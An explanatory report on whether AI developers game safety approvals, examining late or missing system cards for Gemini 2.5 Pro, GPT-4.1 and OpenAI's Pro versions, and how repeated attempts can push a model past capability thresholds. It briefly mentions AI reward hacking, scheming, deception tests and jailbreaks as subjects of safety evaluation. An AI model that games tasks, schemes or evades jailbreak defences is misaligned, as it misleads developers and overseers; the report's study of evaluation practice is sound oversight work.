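# What frontier AI developers' system cards suggest about gaming of safety approvals

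## System cards, safety cases and what counts as gaming

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes on what a model can do, how the developer tested it for danger, and what protections it has. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google and xAI call theirs a model card. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, the card is the main public record of why a company judged a release acceptable. The same company runs the tests, sets the passing mark, decides whether to release the model and writes the card. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating the risks that developers accept before a release.

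Under binding approval, a developer could not train or release a model until an outside authority accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Nuclear operators already work this way. It is uncertain how AI companies would behave under such a rule, but their voluntary documents offer some evidence. Between 2024 and 2026, several system cards came out late, covered a different version of the model, followed a last-minute change of rules, or made claims that outsiders could not check. Some of these episodes look like gaming, but the developers have offered other explanations.

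### Card, framework and safety case

No common standard sets what a system card must contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent cards and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, covering attacks on the model by several outside organisations, assessments of biological risk and tests for deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was more detailed and included investigations of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without really doing it. Google's card for Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90 per cent of the time, and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats a model card as one part of a system card, which covers the whole product around the model. Frontier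 developers do not keep to that distinction. Google's model cards, for example, include frontier safety results.

The passage that matters most for release is usually the one comparing test results with a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must not deploy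 such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development.

A rule-out is a developer's finding that its model falls below a threshold. Companies benefit from rule-outs because they can release models with lighter safeguards and avoid the delay of building heavier ones. The company also writes the threshold and can change it. All twelve frameworks in METR's count provide for updates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found the deeper weakness that many frameworks never explicitly connect a capability to the harm it could do, so the amount of risk the company is accepting stays implicit.

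A safety case has to make that connection. The standard engineering definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to frontier AI, is "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades. A system card involves no such presumption. A company can also follow its framework to the letter without making a safety case. The framework is a policy for all of the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer show both that the model is below the thresholds and that the thresholds are in the right place.

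An invented example shows the parts of a safety case. A developer wants to release a model named Heron, and the risk is that Heron will help an amateur break into a water company's network. The claim is that releasing Heron as an online service will not enable people without security training to do this. Nobody can test the claim on real water companies, so the argument relies on a substitute test. An intruder has to find a software flaw and then write code that exploits it. The developer gives Heron puzzles that require both skills but are easier than a real attack, and reasons that a model that fails them could not be much help with the attack. The evidence is that Heron solved 6 of 50 puzzles, while trainees on a security course solved 31.

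The weak points are the assumptions that link the score to the claim. The puzzles must resemble real attacks. The testers must have got the best out of Heron, using the tools and number of attempts that a determined amateur would have. Customers must also get the same Heron that was tested. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), whose cyber template is the pattern for this example, includes such assumptions in the case as side-claims and lists defeaters, the reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim. Small doubts about each part of a case add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95 per cent confident in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993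 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

A system card for Heron might report only the score. Goemans and colleagues point out that capability tests already rely on an implicit argument for safety. An outsider judging the release from that card would have to reconstruct the argument.

Even a full safety case can leave basic questions unanswered. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about four person-months on it. They thought the case unusually explicit by the standards of the field, but they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and guardrails, or whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding on deployment.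 The argument also rested partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 without anyone acting covertly.

### What developers promised to report

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In the sixth, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment. Companies have to report results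 on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

The words "within scope" narrow the promise considerably. The July text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not require a report from a company that only matched a rival's best model. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that the White House then changed the point of comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. Under either wording, a model weaker than the company's existing flagship is out of scope, and the text does not define "significant". Apple became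 the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, while xAI never signed.

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. They blame the design of the commitments as much as the companies, because the wording was often vague and nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. A low score does not prove inaction, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and some may have kept the others without leaving public evidence.

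Companies made the second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection, IBM and Cohere. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

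These companies pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also pledged to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. They reaffirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations.

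The exceptions in the Seoul commitments matter for the later disputes. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. They may also change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons, so rewriting a framework does not in itself break the commitments.

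Neither set of commitments includes a deadline for the report on a particular model or an express duty to test the exact version released to the public.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means choosing the evidence, tested version, timing or standard so that a system is accepted more easily without being made safer. A developer that adds an effective filter solely to get its system accepted is not gaming, because the filter makes the system safer.

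Gaming requires a choice but not an intent to deceive. Barrett and colleagues describe building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, where the risk is that staff set out to show that their system is safe rather than find out whether it is. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, could then lead an honest team to test a model's hacking skills on tasks unlikely to reveal them. The regulator would get the same misleading score as if the team had chosen those tasks to deceive it. A definition that required bad faith would also leave almost every case undecided, because there is little public evidence of motives.

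Intent still affects how well a remedy works. Barrett and colleagues recommend having other people, first inside the company and then outside it, attack the safety case, much as a prosecutor's bias offsets a defence lawyer's. This should work well against honest bias, but less well against a developer that wanted to conceal something and controlled what the challengers could see.

Heron's developer could game its case in four ways. It could release the model first and publish the results weeks later or never, so that nobody could object in time to affect the release. It could run the puzzles on an early checkpoint, a saved version from partway through training, and then release a later one that had learned more about programming. If Heron had solved 35 puzzles and beaten the trainees, the developer could raise the threshold to the level of professional hackers, which would turn a failure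 into a rule-out. Or it could leave out the score and write that Heron "showed no concerning level of cyber capability", a claim too vague for anyone outside to confirm or refute.

Buhl and colleagues think developers could game any form of regulation. Fixed rules may leave loopholes, and reviewers of safety cases rely on judgement, so they might sometimes approve an inadequate one.

### Three questions for each case

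All four of those moves can also have ordinary causes, and the same three questions help to separate them from gaming.

The test is what the relevant rule required, as worded on the day of release. That rule may be a line in the company's own framework, a public commitment or, in one later case, a California statute. Critics often judge a company by what a careful developer would have done, which is fair but is a separate question from whether it broke the rule. If Heron were weaker than its maker's flagship, a missing report might be bad practice without breaching the White House commitments.

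A departure is stronger evidence of gaming if it changed what the developer was free to do. Suppose Heron's card came out a month late, but the results were sound and the safeguards were the right ones. Outsiders lost a month of scrutiny, and the developer gained little beyond convenience. Now suppose the developer moved the threshold so that Heron, which would have crossed the old one, could go on sale without extra safeguards. This is much stronger evidence of gaming because the change allowed the release, even if the company announced it openly and gave reasons.

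What innocent explanation fits as well? An explanation does so if it accounts for the details, including the timing and direction of the change, about as well as gaming does. Wang and colleagues mention some explanations for missing information. A company may stay silent about its security to avoid helping attackers, or may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government. Developers may also keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so that the last full round of tests covers a slightly older version, and a threshold may move because the company has learned something about the threat. If Heron's developer says that new research prompted the higher threshold, it helps to know whether the research came before or after Heron beat the trainees. Because gaming does not require intent, good faith is not enough to rule it out. The explanation has to give a reason why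 the developer would have made the same choice even if that choice had done nothing to ease acceptance.

The answers are only indirect evidence about binding approval, because the incentives differ. No outside authority could refuse a release on the basis of a voluntary system card. A company may therefore publish a late or thin card because it is busy and gives low priority to a document nobody needs, and a prompt and thorough card shows little about how the same company would act if its launch depended on it. Under binding approval, companies would gain more from a favourable result and so be more tempted to shape the evidence. They would also have more to lose if they were caught, and the regulator could demand the test records, ask which checkpoint they came from and refuse an answer that was too vague. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which effect would be larger.

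The evidence applies best to regulatory approvals when a company's own rule stood in the way of a release. The people who choose the tests and write up the results face some of the same pressure from a threshold that would delay a launch or require expensive safeguards as they would from a regulator's refusal. But they or their employer can also change the threshold.

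## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model card published after release

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first card 22 days later, on 16 April. It published the results of its dangerous-capability tests 12 days after that. The dispute is mostly about when Google ran the tests, when it told the public about them, and whether a model labelled "experimental" had been released.

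### From launch to the lawmakers' letter

In *Gemini 2.5*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced the model for Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, and claimed that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". The post did not mention safety tests. The AI policy newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory because, without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities at all.

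On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the spokesperson mentioned both tests run during development and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team run to inform the release decision. The spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

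Criticism continued after Google published the card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Google added the dangerous-capability results to the card on 28 April and revised it on 9 May to cover a new version of the model. It published the long technical report on 17 June, when it declared the model generally available.

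On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne. The parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose which outside bodies test each model and when they test it.

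Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the AI Security Institute received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The letter was less accurate about the model card. Its signatories wrote that Google had published only a minimal card after a month, but by August it had published two much fuller documents. Their complaint about outside testing was stronger, because Google had taken five months to name any outside testers.

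### What each version reported

| Document | Days after release | Results under Google's safety framework | Hard cyber challenges solved | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First card, 16 April | 22 | None | No figure | No mention |
| Fuller card, 28 April, revised 9 May | 34 and 45 | No critical level reached; cyber alert reached | 4 of 12 | Mentioned without names |
| Technical report, 17 June | 84 | No critical level reached; cyber alert reached | 6 of 12 | Mentioned without names |

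The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentioned the safety framework only in one bullet point, in a list of the kinds of tests performed. It gave no results on dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help with a cyberattack, though Google promised a report on them "coming soon". Its safety results covered ordinary content rules. In automated tests of text replies, for example, the rate of policy violations was 3.6 percentage points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google described the main safety limitations as refusing too often and sounding "preachy".

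Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds, and places an alert threshold well below each one as an early warning. The fuller card, Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), reported that the model had reached no critical level in any of four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive behaviour. But the model had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The critical level there is help that would cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards.

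The evidence that the model was below the critical cyber level was weaker by June. The March version had solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, which are set at the level of an experienced security professional. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives a later score of 6 of 12. In May Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, and in June with "many". A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in up to 50 attempts, so the score does not mean that the model could do such work reliably. Google did not publish the score that would trigger the alert or mark the critical level, so outsiders could not check its judgment that 6 of 12 was low enough.

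Some of the other rule-outs were also tentative. Google had no dedicated test for whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. It answered "Likely no" because the model's typical score on a set of research engineering tasks was poor. Its own experts did not assess open-ended answers about chemical weapons, a subject it left to the outside testers.

It is also unclear when Google ran the framework tests. In the fuller card, it wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach CCLs", meaning the critical levels. The alert thresholds are meant to support this kind of inference. If one model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. By that reasoning, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing the framework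 tests.

The cards don't make clear whether Google ran the framework tests before release. In April Google listed them among activities "held prior to release". In May it no longer said when those activities took place, and it moved the framework tests to a separate section. The change may have been ordinary editing, but the statement of 2 April had not mentioned framework tests, and Google gave no dates for them in either card. Bankston suspected that the company had launched the model before finishing its safety tests, but allowed that it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until a full release.

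If Google did rely on the older model's results, it did so when they were least informative. Inferring a new model's risks from an older model's results assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but in June Google said it had run its full set of tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "marked improvements across the board" over its predecessor. The inference did hold in this case, since by Google's account the new model crossed one alert threshold but no critical level.

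### The "experimental" defence

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, explained the missing card to the news site TechCrunch. According to TIME, Doshi called the model an "experimental" release that Google had already tested for safety. The purpose of such releases was to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. The card would follow at the production launch.

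By then the release was not limited in any ordinary sense. It had begun with developers and paying subscribers, and on 28 March Google (2025) announced that Workspace business customers could use the model too. A day later the company opened it to every Gemini app user for free. In the announcement, reproduced by Android Authority (2025), the Gemini team said it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

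The day after Doshi's remarks, Google began selling access at much higher volumes, still without having published a model card. Google had limited developers to 25 requests a day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025), they could now send 2,000 a minute with no daily maximum. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, called the model "our most in demand".

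"Experimental" could also mean that the model was unfinished, and Google did replace the March version in May. But the label "preview", which Google used from April, did not always mean that a model was unfinished. Google made the 5 June preview the stable release on 17 June, according to its *Gemini 2.5* post for developers (2025). Doshi (2025), in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, noted that companies including Snap had already been using the latest Gemini 2.5 models in production for weeks.

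The defence is more convincing as a description of Google's existing practice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its published cards, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released the model "as an experimental model only". Google therefore seems to have applied the same policy to an earlier, less celebrated model, which makes it less likely that it chose the label to hide Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. But under this policy, a model could be in public use until its successor arrived without ever getting a card.

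### Two late cards from OpenAI

OpenAI had also published a system card late, before Google did. It released GPT-4o, then its flagship model, on 13 May 2024 and published the system card on 8 August, 87 days later. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the report was right, the speed of the launch affected the testing as well as the publication of the system card.

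By TIME's count, OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, 22 days after releasing it in February 2025. Google took the same time to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 34 days to publish dangerous-capability results. OpenAI also said it had tested Deep Research rigorously before launch, and it gave the newsletter Transformer some information about those tests on request. Google had not responded to Transformer's questions by the time the newsletter published.

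Late cards were therefore common enough in this period that Google's delay needs no special explanation. The practice can still do harm, but a habit shared by two rivals is weaker evidence of a plan to hide one model's results.

### Whether Google became more prompt

The change began before the parliamentarians wrote their letter. In its *Gemini 2.5* post of May 2025, Google said it was "taking extra time" for frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts as it prepared Deep Think, a mode that lets Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter.

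For later models, the index gives only the date of each card's latest revision. If that date matches the launch date, the card must have existed on launch day. This is the case for Gemini 3 Pro, launched on 18 November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, launched on 19 February 2026. Both models were previews for developers at the time, so Google was no longer using the preview label as a reason to delay publishing a card. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, which is consistent with prompt publication but does not prove it, because a revision would have replaced the original date.

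The contents improved as well. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives framework results for five areas, including a new finding that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. It refers readers to a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail. Readers in February 2026 could therefore see this kind of finding on the first day, whereas in 2025 it had taken 34 days. The card itself does not meet the parliamentarians' third request, because it does not name any outside testers.

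### Late reporting or gaming?

Google had committed to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its own launch claims put the model within the scope of the White House commitments. The commitments set no deadline, and Google did eventually publish the results. A report published weeks after launch is little use to anyone who wants to question the launch, but it does not clearly break the wording of the commitments.

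Google's silence about outside testers comes closer to a breach. Under the Seoul commitments, it had to explain any role outsiders played, and when Fortune asked in April, it could have said that the British institute did not have access to the model before release. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating the spirit of the duty to assess models before deployment and explicitly violating the duty to explain who was involved.

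Publishing the card late probably did not allow a release that Google's own rules would have blocked. Passing an alert threshold led to more testing and faster work on safeguards but did not require Google to withhold the model, so the company could still have launched on 25 March with the same results in hand. Publishing late let Google avoid awkward questions about cyberattacks at launch. If the framework tests were unfinished that day, Google benefited more, because it also avoided waiting for a result that might have been worse.

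Haste explains the late model card about as well as gaming does. Google was rushing out a popular model, had skipped the card for an earlier experimental one, and disclosed an unwelcome cyber result when it did publish. Haste explains less well why Google said nothing about the testers for five months, or why it called the model experimental after making it available to everyone. Google used that label to decide for itself when its duty to report began, and developers could do the same if a regulator left "release" undefined.

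## GPT-4.1 and the Pro models: releases without a card of their own

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in the same week that Google published its late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Over the following year, OpenAI also sold "Pro" versions of its main models, which take longer to answer and score higher, without cards of their own. It argued that a Pro version is the same model with more computation, so tests of the ordinary version should cover it.

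### The "not a frontier model" exemption

OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for programmers and at first sold it only through its API, which lets other companies build a model into their own software. OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding" in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*. Whether it counted as a frontier model depended on which ability one compared. GPT-4.1 completed 54.6 per cent of the tasks in a standard test of software repair, against 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 49.3 per cent for o3-mini, the best of the older OpenAI models in the comparison. On competition mathematics, however, it scored 48.1 per cent and o3-mini scored 87.3 per cent.

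Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that OpenAI and other companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, thought the model added very little risk beyond that of models already on sale, but disliked the precedent. OpenAI had not published even a sentence saying that it had run its usual tests and found nothing worrying. Mowshowitz also pointed out that a cheaper, faster model can create new risks without being more capable, because some kinds of misuse become practical or profitable only when each attempt costs less.

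OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model matched GPT-4o on the standard safety evaluations, introduced no new ways of interacting with it and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*.

The comparison with o3 is a good argument. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, in the same week as GPT-4.1. It had found o3 below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so GPT-4.1, a weaker model, was probably below it too. This is a safer inference than Google's from Gemini 2.0 to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But OpenAI could have made the argument in a paragraph at launch, and customers went a month without it.

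In May OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company describing the contents as "a subset of our safety evaluation results", which it would update periodically. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, it scored only 0.23, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini. Businesses building on the model would have wanted that result when it was released in April. The other scores VentureBeat reported covered factual accuracy and whether the model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict. None of them measured dangerous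 capabilities, which are the main reason for having a system card at release.

### The same model with more computation

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a developer can have the model work on the same question several times at once, then choose the best attempt or combine several. This is called parallel test-time compute, where "test time" means when someone uses the model, not when the developer trains it. It doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. A Pro version therefore raises a different problem from a later checkpoint, whose weights have changed since the tests.

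When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the underlying model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it should have said so.

Two months later OpenAI did say so in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which called the safety results for the ordinary reasoning version "strong proxies" for Pro and gave this as the reason for not repeating those tests. The exception was biology, where the ordinary version was near the High threshold and extra computation could raise some scores. OpenAI therefore measured Pro separately and treated the model as High in either setting.

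That exception makes the handling of o3-pro harder to defend. GPT-5's biology scores were about the same as o3's, both in OpenAI's tests and in those of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk. If GPT-5 was close enough to the High threshold in August for its Pro version to need its own biology tests, o3 was probably close enough in June for o3-pro to need them too. OpenAI instead relied on its judgment that o3 was below High and released o3-pro without publishing separate results, though it may have run the tests privately.

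The dispute returned in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in Thinking and Pro versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces only the Thinking version. Two outside researchers argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks, and that they could find no safety evaluations of it. They had discovered the gap by accident with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro. They spent $6,000 running it on a set of biology research tasks, and it did considerably better than the ordinary version. They looked for official results to check theirs against and found none. They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the strongest system available for such tasks for at least two months.

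The researchers later added a correction saying that the gap went back at least to o3-pro, when other people had complained about it. The correction also said that Pro was probably not a separate model, only the Thinking version with added software that runs and compares several attempts. They still wanted a small independent team to test such systems after release, because OpenAI had written that parallel computation could raise scores, and outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had checked for this. They considered a catastrophe from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's misuse filters also cover it.

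OpenAI's position has a reasonable basis. Anyone with API access can ask the ordinary version a question twenty times and then have it pick the best answer. A finding that the ordinary version is safe to sell has to hold for customers who do this, so in principle it holds for Pro as well. But this reasoning works only if the tests gave the ordinary version a similar amount of help. In both the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards, OpenAI warned that its scores were a lower bound and that longer runs or different supporting software might produce higher ones. Pro also gives this extra help to people who would never set it up themselves. This matters most in biology, where the High threshold concerns what a novice could do.

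### When more attempts cross a threshold

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at solving half of a set of hard tasks. The ordinary version solves each task 20 per cent of the time, so the developer concludes that it is below the threshold. The Pro version makes ten attempts at each task, and a selector chooses one to submit. All ten attempts fail about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so at least one is correct 89 per cent of the time. If the selector always picks a correct answer when there is one, Pro scores 89 per cent, well above the threshold. If it does so in only 80 per cent of those cases, Pro still scores 71 per cent. If it chooses at random, Pro scores 20 per cent, the same as the ordinary version.

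So a lot depends on how easy it is to recognise success. A selector can run code that attacks a computer and see whether it gets in, but ten plausible laboratory protocols are much harder to tell apart without trying them.

The gain also depends on how the 20 per cent success rate is spread across tasks. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the rest gains nothing from ten attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute that fall between this case and that of equally hard tasks with independent attempts. On expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.4 per cent of single attempts and solved 71.4 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 98 per cent in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from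 66.7 per cent with one attempt to 90.5 per cent with five. The margins of error were wide, but more attempts seem to have helped considerably while leaving some tasks out of reach.

Some tests already account for repeated attempts. In GPT-5's hacking puzzles, OpenAI scored the model on whether any of 12 attempts succeeded. Always picking the best of 12 attempts would give the same score, so a Pro version that only chose among 12 or fewer could not be expected to do better. The proxy argument works well for tests of this kind, but less well if the test allows only one attempt, or if Pro makes many more attempts than the testers did or combines good ideas from several failed ones.

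It can also fail on long tasks. If an attack had five steps, the model got each step right 20 per cent of the time and one mistake ended the run, the ordinary version would finish about one run in 3,000. Testers who allowed 12 runs would almost certainly see no successes. If Pro made ten attempts at each step and a perfect selector chose the best one before moving on, it would finish 57 per cent of its runs. No real selector is perfect, but a test of the ordinary version would miss almost all of any gain.

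GPT-5's cyber results are consistent with this possibility. The ordinary version failed every unaided attempt at five exercises on simulated networks, but it occasionally completed two of the exercises when given a rough plan. OpenAI reported no result for Pro on these exercises. Pro probably still remained below the High threshold, since the ordinary version also failed all four hard challenges set by the security firm Pattern Labs.

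### Which rule-outs were exposed

| Pro version | OpenAI's rating of the ordinary version | Published tests of Pro |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | Below High in all three categories | None; readers referred to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | High in biology, below High in cyber | Biology |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | High in biology, below High in cyber | None that the critics could find |
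| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | High in biology and cyber | None that the critics could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | High in biology and cyber | Some in biology and cyber |

When the ordinary version already had a High rating, OpenAI had to apply the High safeguards whatever Pro scored, so testing Pro could only have mattered for the much more distant Critical threshold. The missing tests mattered more where OpenAI had ruled out a High rating for the ordinary version. Besides o3-pro in biology, the main example is GPT-5.2 Pro in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated its next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, High. In OpenAI's later comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of the simulated network exercises, while GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, passed 53 per cent. Pro's extra computation might have closed part of that gap, but no public results show how much.

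OpenAI handled GPT-5.5 more carefully, repeating the proxy rule but testing Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.67 per cent, above the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent, while the ordinary version scored below it. On a set of biochemistry tests, the ordinary version improved on GPT-5.4 by 1.35 percentage points and Pro by 8.29. Both gains were far below the 30-point threshold OpenAI had set in advance for further investigation. Neither result changed the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating the launch as High in biology.

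OpenAI also did not rely on the proxy rule to show that GPT-5.5 was below Critical in cybersecurity. It had the model search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, with a large amount of computation and tools that confirmed whether an attack worked. This comes close to testing the ordinary version under Pro conditions, and is a better answer to the critics than an assurance that the two versions are alike.

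How OpenAI treats Pro in the GPT-6 generation is less clear. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that paying users would get a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists appendices on two related models, Sol and Luna, and on a line of agents called dots, but none on Pro. The card's safety overview doesn't mention Pro either, whereas OpenAI explained its approach to Pro at the start of the GPT-5.5 card. This makes little difference to the cybersecurity rating, because OpenAI already rates Astra Critical, its highest level. Pro's extra computation could still matter in any category where Astra is below a threshold.

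### What the rules required and what OpenAI gained

The White House commitments probably did not require a report on GPT-4.1, which led in coding but was not OpenAI's most powerful model overall. It is less clear whether they required one for the Pro versions. The commitments covered "new significant model public releases", and OpenAI can fairly say that giving a model more computation does not make it a new one. But OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 Pro to people who wanted maximum performance on complex tasks, and the GPT-5.4 card did not show how the Pro version performed on dangerous tasks.

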